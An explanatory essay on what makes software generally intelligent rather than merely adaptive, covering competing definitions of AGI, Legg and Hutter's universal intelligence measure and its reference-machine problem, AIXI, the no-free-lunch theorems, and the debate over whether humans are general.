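# What makes software generally intelligent rather than merely adaptive

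## What do "intelligent", "general" and "adaptive" mean when said of software?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software with broad competence, usually at or above the human level. Definitions differ on how broad and how high. Most software falls far short of all of them, but much of it adjusts to its circumstances. A video-call program lowers the picture quality when the connection slows down. A spam filter changes what it blocks after its user moves a few messages out of the junk folder. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network, may have several ways of breaking in and try another when one fails. Hardly anyone would call these programs generally intelligent, but it takes some work to say what they lack, partly because "intelligent" and "adaptive" each have several meanings and people switch between them without noticing.

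*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", while Roger Schank says it means "getting better over time". A program that solves hard problems but never changes is therefore intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Schank's. Legg and Hutter still found a common core: intelligence belongs to an agent (a thing that acts) dealing with its surroundings, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent copes when goals and surroundings vary.

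### The basic terms

An *environment* is whatever a system acts on and receives observations from. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent's moves, while the environment of a program that looks after an office network is the network, including the other software and the people on it. A *task* is a piece of work with a stated or scorable measure of success, such as winning a particular game or restoring a particular server from its backup within the hour. A *domain* is a family of tasks that draw on similar knowledge, such as chess, law or network administration. The boundaries between domains are largely a matter of convenience (translation could be one domain or several hundred), which makes domains hard to count.

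A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn what it has observed into its next action. It can be a single line, such as "if something moves, switch on the light", or a calculation with billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. *Skill* is how well a system performs one task or a known set of tasks. A chess rating, for example, measures skill. A *narrow system* is competent in only one domain or a few, even if it is highly competent there.

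*Adaptation* is a change in behaviour that follows a change in circumstances and serves some goal. *Learning* is more specific, because it requires experience to make a lasting change to the policy itself. The spam filter learns, but the video-call program only adapts, since it will respond to next year's slow connection exactly as it does to this year's. Other definitions of adaptation exist. *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?* reports a use of the word for a system's choice among programs it already has, which fits the video-call program. Russell Ackoff's 1971 definition, reproduced for systems engineers in SEBoK's *Adaptability*, covers any system that can change itself or its environment when it is falling short of its goals, including a heater with a temperature switch.

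*Generalisation* is success on cases that differ from the ones a system's makers built it for or trained it on. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a face-recognition system that learns its task in Japan and then recognises faces correctly in the United States, the Netherlands or Kenya. The paper calls this "adaptation", but notes that the word means something else for living things, where a successful adaptation, such as bird migration, helps an animal survive or reproduce. "Generalisation" seems the better word for the face-recognition case, because the same policy works on new faces without any change to the system.

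### Four questions about one system

Someone who asks whether a program is intelligent may be asking how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, whether it can learn tasks its makers never had in mind, or whether it pursues a goal. A good answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for a good answer to the others. The word "general" is also ambiguous. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the ability to do many tasks fixed in advance and the capacity to be trained for any task. A program could do many fixed tasks without being trainable for new ones.

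A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. In a thin sense it pursues an end, because if someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on until the room is back at the set temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to having a goal. The thermostat does its one task well, but it learns nothing, so its policy stays the same however long it is used.

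A program's level of skill is separate from its breadth. A chess engine plays better than any human, but all of its skill lies in one domain. If the rules changed so that knights moved differently, the engine could not learn the new game from an explanation and a few tries, as a moderately good human player could. A programmer would have to alter it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), makes the same point by contrasting pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the earliest large language models, which he describes as barely articulate but general.

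A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its core is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Ordinary software called a *harness* supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions, so that the model's output can become a web search or a command on a computer. Such an agent can draft a contract, correct a program and plan a journey, which no chess engine can, but its competence is uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a test battery based on human psychology, on which the tested models had a "jagged" profile. They were strong on tasks that rely on knowledge and badly deficient in storing new long-term memories.

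In one respect, the agent can learn tasks its makers never had in mind, because a user can explain an unfamiliar task and the agent will often manage it. But in ordinary use the model's weights stay fixed, so what the agent has picked up lasts only as long as the text of the conversation or any notes the harness keeps. Its goal comes mostly from whoever writes the instructions, and changes when the instructions do.

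### Three sources of adaptation

If a program failed last month and works this month, it may have changed itself while running. The spam filter does this, changing its policy each time its user moves an email out of the spam folder.

An adaptation may instead have come from a population of varying copies. If a program copies itself with occasional errors, most of the errors ruin the copy, but a few help it survive, and the copies with helpful errors leave more copies behind. Eventually the population can survive something that would have wiped it out earlier, although no single copy changed its behaviour. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

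Software can also seem to adapt because people revised its code. Suppose an antivirus company notices a new kind of attack on Monday, and its staff write a rule against it and update customers' machines by Tuesday. To the customers, the program has adapted quickly, but the company's staff did the thinking.

Different kinds of adaptation can look identical from outside. If a worm gets past a defence that stopped it a week earlier, its code may have searched for a way through, a variant may have survived by luck, or its author may have released a new version. We learn much about what the program can do by itself only if its code did the searching.

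Language models fit this division awkwardly. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which looks like a running program learning from experience. The developers then stop changing the parameters and release the model. A better model appears the following year because people trained another one. So whether a language model learns depends on whether training counts as part of the system.

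The source of a system's intelligence may also not matter. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure" so as to predict and control better across a range of environments. The structure may be learned or evolved, and it may sit in one place or be spread over a collective. By this definition, a whole population of evolving programs could be intelligent. That seems fair, provided the population is treated as the intelligent system, since a single copy taken from it may be only what the paper calls a brittle policy, which does not count as intelligent.

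### Does intelligence require adaptability?

Some researchers define intelligence in terms of adaptation. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang contrasts "instinctive" systems with adaptive ones, whose behaviour changes towards achieving their goals better. He remarks that few people dispute that intelligence means adaptation, but that mainstream AI has left little room for this idea. His short definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is the starting point for Thórisson's *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020). The survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) likewise reserves "AGI" for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

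Three specialists in self-adaptive software, meaning programs that reconfigure themselves while running, could not settle the question they posed in *Is Adaptivity a Core Property of Intelligent Systems?* (2019). ElSaid, Desell and Krutz, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, disagreed about a motion detector that turns on the lights in a classroom. Two of them were willing to call it intelligent because it acquires a piece of knowledge (someone is in the room) and applies it. The other held that a system should not count as intelligent if it is entirely pre-programmed and never modifies its state or behaviour.

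The trouble with the stricter view is that it excludes more than motion detectors. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. ElSaid and colleagues point out that once developers stop updating the weights, the network differs from the if-statements in a smart thermostat only in scale. Many machine-learning researchers would still call it intelligent. ElSaid and colleagues classify even a very deep image-recognition network as non-adaptive if its weights are frozen, but they count a tiny network with a memory cell as adaptive because its internal state changes with its input. The large network would also be adaptive if it kept updating its weights in use.

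They also refuse to draw the line by complexity, since it would be absurd to say that 999 artificial neurons are unintelligent and 1,000 are intelligent. This objection is weaker than it looks, because heaps exist even though there is no exact number of grains at which a heap begins. They add that regulators may forbid adaptive behaviour in some complex systems, and cite a rule that aircraft components must be deterministic, meaning that they always respond to the same inputs in the same way. But a program can learn from its inputs and still be deterministic, as long as it responds in the same way when given the same inputs in the same order.

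The three did agree that adaptability would be essential to an imagined humanoid robot that does whatever people commonly do, because it would meet more situations than any designer could list beforehand, its objectives would keep changing, and it would have to work out its own strategies. Their overall verdict is the paper's subtitle, "It Depends". These are only three people's deliberations, but the humanoid case does suggest why adaptability and generality are often confused, because the wider the range of tasks, the less the designers can prepare. It doesn't quite prove that a general system must adapt, since a fixed policy that generalises widely enough might also cope with situations nobody listed. Much of the disagreement among AGI researchers is about whether that would be enough.

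### The name "AGI", and why it has no agreed definition

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the phrase. In a 1958 speech quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Herbert Simon predicted machines that could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discussed future arms races, to describe systems that could replace human brains in industrial and military work. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he heard of Gubrud's paper only years later. He preferred the phrase to "strong AI" partly because the opposite term, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting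 when applied to a program like Deep Blue, which played chess rather well. He admits that "general" is not ideal, since no real system will ever be totally general.

Researchers share the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) but disagree about what it means. Aguilera Briones compares several influential definitions and finds that they measure different things: one rates breadth and depth of performance, another compares a system's cognitive profile with that of a well-educated adult, and another measures how efficiently it picks up new skills. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a performance-based definition. These results should not carry much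 weight, because a single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, and the evidence is now old. But the creators' own descriptions of their definitions make it clear that they measure different things.

More test results would probably not end the disagreement over what counts as general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it comes from conflicting values and goals. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so which abilities matter depends on the labour market. People who want to understand minds, or who care about unpaid work, have no particular reason to use that definition.

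Commercial interest has the same effect. Many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that a company's definition tends to become tied to the features of its own best model. Some claims about AGI come with no definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip-maker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

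## Can intelligence be measured as success across all environments?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn the common core of the informal definitions into a single number. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalize each part of that definition, taking "a wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, gives any agent, such as a person, a dog or a program, a score between 0 and 1. If the definition works, a program's general intelligence has a numerical value, even if nobody can calculate it exactly.

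### Agent, environment and reward

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can be any rule that turns the history so far into a next action, so Legg and Hutter's "agent" is a policy in the sense of the previous section. Its internal workings don't matter, so a human pressing keys would qualify.

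Rewards take the place of instructions. Nobody can explain a task to a dog, or to most programs, but a trainer can give the dog a treat when it does the right thing and let it work out what the treats are for. The environment therefore defines the task by determining when rewards arrive.

In an example from *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), a robot faces three buttons and three cells, and a ball appears in a random cell each round. Pressing the matching button earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, while a wrong button earns nothing. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, so its expected total is 1/3. A robot that always presses the matching button earns every reward, for a total of 1. A robot that presses at random for two rounds while it works out the rule, then always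 presses the matching button, has an expected total of 1/2.

This expected total reward is *V*, and each agent has one *V* for each environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, because otherwise many agents would collect infinite totals and tie. The usual alternative is to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose the rate, and any rate gives little weight to rewards beyond some point. If that point is five moves ahead, the agent can see far enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

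### Why simpler environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter combine the many values of V into one score by adding them up, giving more weight to simple environments. The environments cannot all have the same weight because there are infinitely many computable ones.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, or *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have an enormous K, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. An environment's K is the length of the shortest program that computes the probability of each observation and reward after any history.

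An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, which means that each extra bit halves it. If π stands for the agent and μ for an environment, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment that respects the limit on rewards.

The weights have to shrink quickly for the sum to stay finite, but Legg and Hutter also give simple environments more weight because they want agents that use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to do better on average. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is marked correct for predicting 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. When simple environments carry most of the weight, an agent that bets on simple patterns will mostly be right. The unequal weights are also why they think their definition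 escapes the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern averages that treat all problems alike.

An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. For example, an environment could produce very intricate observations but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K, would be high, but an agent that did nothing would succeed in it.

### A worked example with three environments

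Suppose only three environments existed, and their shortest programs were 0, 10 and 110, which are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist agent earns 1 in the third environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist agent earns 0.5 in all three.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
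| Third | 110 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The generalist easily scores higher overall, although it never matches the specialist at the specialist's own task. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It has a very high V in chess, but chess has a complex description and therefore a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little elsewhere. They argue that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would outscore it, because almost every environment has simple regularities to exploit.

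The same goes for a program that is superb at spreading through one kind of computer network. Even if we count each newly reached machine as a reward, perfect success adds no more to the score than the combined weight of the environments that resemble such networks. (Legg and Hutter remark that if number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.)

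But a narrow agent does not necessarily score low. A specialist in the *first* environment would get 0.5 and beat the generalist. An agent loses points mainly by failing in environments with short programs, so one that handles only a single, extremely simple environment may lose less than we would expect. This looks like a defect in a measure of general intelligence, and the question of who decides which environments are simple makes it worse.

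Suppose we swap the codes of the first and third environments, so that the program 0 now produces the third and 110 produces the first. The agents and environments behave as before, but the specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist still scores 0.4375, so their ranking has reversed.

Swapping the codes means changing the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. It has to be a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation, but there are infinitely many of those, and they differ much as programming languages do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of a machine resembling the language Lisp, on which environments that are easy to describe with lists would weigh more. A machine resembling Prolog, a language of logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

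The choice of machine matters more for universal intelligence than for many other uses of K. Moving to another machine can increase K by at most the length of a translator program that lets the new machine run the old programs. For a string with a K of a billion, a ten-bit translator makes a negligible difference. But universal intelligence has K in the exponent, so ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the environments with the most weight are those with the shortest programs. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

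### AIXI and the badly chosen machine

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined some years earlier and on which the measure is based. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its history. It gives each one a probability based on its simplicity and how well it accounts for that history. AIXI then calculates the total reward it can expect from each possible action, averaged over these environments, and takes the best action. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires K, and even with K the calculation would take far too long. As a theoretical ideal, though, it had many proofs in its favour.

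Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, much reduced the significance of those proofs by asking what happens on a badly chosen reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", they construct a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the rule, but never gives any reward after the agent first breaks it. An AIXI that uses this machine will keep to the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It also never learns that breaking the rule would not really end its rewards, because it would have to break the rule to find out.

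Some versions of AIXI are therefore about as unintelligent as an agent can be by the ordinary measure. If a rule scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, the AIXI that obeys it does too. When predicting a series of zeros and ones, such an AIXI could get stuck predicting only a third of them correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

We can also leave the agent alone and choose the measure's machine to suit it. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can then come as close as we like to the maximum score. Ordinary AIXI can score close to zero if we put nearly all the weight on an environment in which its first action leads to no reward ever again and any other first action leads to full reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

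The machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should consider them unnatural. Proving that bad machines exist doesn't show that two sensible choices of machine would often lead to conflicting assessments of real agents. But to rule out the bad machines on principle, we would need to say what makes a machine natural, and Leike and Hutter knew of no successful attempt. Markus Müller had tried comparing machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable solution.

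Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but a standard machine is what we were looking for. This test might not exclude the bad machines either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if the agent should break its rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the rule is simple, and "do nothing" is a very simple rule.

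A later theorem perhaps shows most clearly what the reference machine does. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under some weak conditions, any measure of this weighted kind is equivalent to performance in one particular environment. In the three-environment example, that single environment would begin with a lottery that turns it into the first environment with probability 4/7, the second with 2/7 and the third with 1/7. The generalist can then expect 0.5 and the specialist 1/7, which are their original scores divided by 0.875. We can therefore describe success across "all environments" as success in a single lottery whose odds depend on the reference machine, and the paper still describes the choice of that machine as "highly nontrivial".

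One could deliberately choose how likely each environment is in the test. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that the complexity measure can take world knowledge into account, which would alter the set of environments that count as simple. Legg and Veness likewise suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as it is in life. That seems a sensible way to assess software that people intend to use, but somebody has to decide what the world is like, and Legg and Hutter had hoped to keep such decisions out of the measure.

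### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could compute the score. Finding an environment's K requires finding the shortest program that produces it. We could run every program in order of length, but some never stop, and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will. However long we wait, a shorter program that is still running might turn out to produce the environment. There are also infinitely many environments to try, and the interaction with each can go on forever.

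Legg and Hutter accept all this. They compare intelligence with randomness, which has a precise definition that no finite set of tests can fully verify, although people test sequences for randomness all the time. They would rather test a clean definition imperfectly than weaken it to suit the tests. This is a fair defence against the complaint about computability, but it doesn't help with the reference machine, because the definition leaves the choice of machine open.

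Legg and Veness built a test that doesn't require calculating K. They generate programs at random, as if by tossing a coin for each bit until the program is complete. A given 3-bit program turns up one time in eight and a given 10-bit program one time in 1,024, so short programs appear more often without anyone having to calculate a weight. The agent interacts with the environment that each program produces, and its average reward is the estimate of its intelligence. An earlier test did require the complexity of its items, and calculating it for a single program of 15 symbols meant running over two trillion programs.

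They chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added a ninth symbol that produces random values. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round, which removed the ones that never stop. About 90 per cent of programs stayed within the limit. One bit in each program determined whether its rewards and punishments were swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

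They then tested several learning programs on runs of up to 100,000 rounds. In the longest runs, the random agent scored lowest, and an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, ignoring what it observes, scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. It did not score highest in shorter runs, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Allowing MC-AIXI more search before each action consistently raised its score.

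Legg and Veness expected this order, and it held under small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape. They call this a single data point, since they tried only one reference machine. All the learners were general-purpose, so the test didn't show whether real specialists would rank where the theory predicts.

Legg and Veness report that, in a related test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared humans with simple Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a small table of numbers. The humans did no better in small artificial environments of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect, plausibly, that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score very highly, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. But most people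 will find fault with a test of general intelligence if it cannot distinguish a person from such a simple algorithm.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that sampling alone would not give a good test, because simple environments would dominate the sample. They estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a K of 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight, leaving 5 per cent for all the rest, "where more interesting things might happen". An agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but clumsy at simple ones would therefore score badly. Many simple environments are also useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always gives the same reward.

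They therefore keep only environments in which the agent can, at every point, still affect its rewards within some fixed number of actions, even if its earlier mistakes have permanent consequences. They also replace K with a measure that a computer can calculate, the program's length plus the logarithm of its longest response time. An environment that takes a year to respond no longer counts as simple just because its program is short.

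They aimed to design an *anytime* test, which the examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score. The estimate improves the longer the test runs. It should suit any examinee, however slow or fast, inept or brilliant. Complex environments, however, need long interactions. A thousand rounds are usually plenty for an environment of complexity 5, but in a very complex one a highly intelligent agent might still look like a random one after a thousand rounds because it has not seen enough. The test therefore adapts the environments to the examinee's level as it runs, so that it spends little time on ones that are far too easy or too hard.

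### Computing cost and built-in competence

Universal intelligence does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Veness's test did not penalize MC-AIXI for needing far more than the other agents. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters a great deal to engineers but is not part of what "intelligence" means. Pei Wang takes the opposite view, defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. The rat example does seem to show that we don't divide ability by brain size, but it doesn't show that we would call a program intelligent if it needed a billion years to choose a chess move. Legg and Hutter's definition would not lower that program's score for the delay.

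The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter would call this machine intelligent too if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, and they "simply do not care" how it did so.

The score also does not distinguish what an agent has learned from what its designers built in. In the game with the ball and the buttons, a robot with the right rule built in has an expected score of 1, while a robot that needs two rounds to work out the rule has an expected score of only 1/2. Built-in competence therefore beats learning within a single environment. This changes across many environments, because another game might look the same at first but reward pressing the button to the right of the ball. No fixed reaction to the ball can succeed in both games, so an agent that does well in both must let its early rewards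 affect what it presses later.

A high score therefore requires behaviour that changes with experience, which partly answers the earlier question of whether a general system must adapt. But the policy itself doesn't have to change, since Legg and Hutter's policies take the whole history as input. A neural network with frozen weights could score highly if it used that history well enough, and so could a lookup table. Leike and Hutter show that if later rewards count for less and less, a program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period and acting arbitrarily afterwards. The table would be far too large to build, but if designers somehow knew all the right actions in advance and wrote them down, their program would get full credit for them.

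## How wide must the range of tasks be?

Legg and Hutter chose the widest range they could, every environment that a computer could simulate. Most people who define AGI use a narrower range, usually some of the tasks humans do. The choice matters because a program can be general over one range and narrow over another.

### Four candidate ranges

If a system had to be competent in every computable environment, nothing would qualify, not even AIXI, because in some environments a wrong first action rules out any later reward. Legg and Hutter score systems instead of passing or failing them, but someone still has to decide how high a score makes a program general.

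A more popular range is the set of cognitive (non-physical) tasks that people can typically do. This excludes chess engines, spam filters and computer worms, but a program with no body could qualify. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) credits Legg and Goertzel with popularising this version, but objects that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. This matters because some people can translate Finnish poetry and others can diagnose rare blood diseases, but nobody can do everything that at least one person can do. A definition that required all of it would exclude every human. The range of tasks that nearly everyone can do is much smaller, and a program could cover it without being able to practise law.

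OpenAI's charter uses the labour market, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An agent that needs a person to approve every step would not count, however skilled, and neither would one that only equalled human workers. Morris and colleagues like that the definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside, and they grant that economic value is measurable. But some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system might also be able to do a job that the law reserves for humans, and it would produce no economic value there. Morris and colleagues prefer to count a system's abilities whether or not people allow it to use them.

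The economic range also changes over time. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, the neural network researcher Yann LeCun recalls that a mathematician could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms. Nobody pays for that now, because computers do it better. So a system could stop qualifying as AGI without changing at all, if the price of the work it did best collapsed.

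The charter doesn't say whether "work" includes physical work. Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI didn't mean it to, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. If "work" includes nursing and bricklaying, it is much harder for a language-model agent without a body to qualify.

Older descriptions of general machine intelligence included physical tasks. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean the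 ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

That history makes the omission look rather convenient, but there is also a good reason for it. A person paralysed from the neck down would fail the coffee test, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. They allow that a system may need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world, which would make a body a means to AGI.

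### Why no learner can be good at everything

The "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, limit how wide the range of tasks can be. Roughly, they show that no method of learning or searching beats any other when we average over all possible problems and give each the same weight. A tiny example shows how this can be true even though some learning programs are plainly better than others.

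Suppose a lamp flashes three times, each time red (R) or green (G). A learner sees the first two flashes and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences: RRR, RRG, RGR, RGG, GRR, GRG, GGR and GGG. One learner always predicts that the second colour will repeat, and it is right for RRR, RGG, GRR and GGG. Another always predicts a change, and it is right for the other four. A third always predicts red, and it also gets four right. Any other rule would get four right too, because each pair of opening flashes occurs in two sequences, one ending in red and one in green, and a prediction is right for only one of them.

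Now suppose the lamp never changes colour twice in a row, which rules out RGR and GRG. The learner that predicts a repeat is now right in four of the remaining six cases, and the one that predicts a change is right in only two. The learners are the same as before, but the first one's built-in assumption that colours tend to persist happens to suit this lamp.

It is strange to average over all possible problems, because almost all of them are noise. Among long sequences of flashes, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The rest are effectively coin tosses, so a system's inability to predict them is not a serious failing.

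So the theorems rule out a learner that is better than the others at everything, and with it the idea of competence at every possible problem. A learner could still do well at chess, law and cookery if these share some structure it can use. They may well do so, since in all three, what worked before tends to work again in similar circumstances, and a large problem often breaks into smaller ones. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorems' conclusion in the same way when they give simple environments more weight.

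### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) argue that generality is the wrong target. People usually justify a human range of tasks by saying that humans are the one example of general intelligence we have. Goldfeder et al. call this reasoning circular, because it defines generality by what humans can do and then concludes that humans are general.

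Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed for survival. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Training doesn't remove these limits. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but they say he is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. LeCun said in his conversation with Manyika that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget wouldn't beat us at chess. He also said on a podcast that we fail to notice our own narrowness because we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", according to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025).

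Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them bad at long-term planning.

Goldfeder and colleagues then sort the usual definitions of AGI by how they fail. They argue that a definition covering everything computable is not feasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. A definition limited to human tasks, or to paid ones, is not really about generality. A definition based on performing tasks is hard to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. They propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful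 tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They support this by arguing that a system with a fixed amount of energy to spend on learning will do better at a few tasks than at many, and that as the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy for each approaches zero. They point to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeds because it was designed for that one problem. They doubt that a system built to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry could match a specialist at either.

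This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorems and weaker than they are. It assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others, but learning French makes Spanish easier to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several related tasks can help, and that it can do harm when the tasks conflict. They also count models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as evidence for specialisation. But the user of such a model still has one system that handles all the queries. If a general system can have specialised parts, the benefits of specialisation are only weak evidence against generality.

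Goldfeder and colleagues propose a wider target than most definitions of AGI require, a system that could learn to beat humans at any human task and then go on to useful tasks beyond them. Measuring how fast a system adapts doesn't settle which tasks it should be able to learn. A system may learn board games in minutes and never learn to comfort a child, so someone has to decide how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues postpone that decision by leaving "useful" undefined. Still, their emphasis on learning has an advantage over a checklist of skills, which can never be complete, because a test of learning can use a sample of tasks that are new to the system.

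Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already replied to the podcast version of LeCun's argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his posts, in which he calls LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accuses him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He says a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind today's chatbots are approximately general in this sense. He also takes LeCun's chess example as evidence that human brains are general, since he finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, or build a 747.

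Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a minute fraction of the possible problems with the time and memory they actually have, and that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant.

Neither side's most mathematical argument settles much. Hassabis appeals to Turing machines, which can run any program, but running a program is different from discovering it from experience. A laptop with enough memory added can also run any program, yet it learns nothing until someone installs a learning program. The opposing argument, from fractions, is too strict rather than too lenient. Every finite system handles a vanishing share of all possible problems, so by that measure a person is no more general than a spam filter. Most of those problems are also noise, like the long sequences of flashes, so being unable to solve them matters little.

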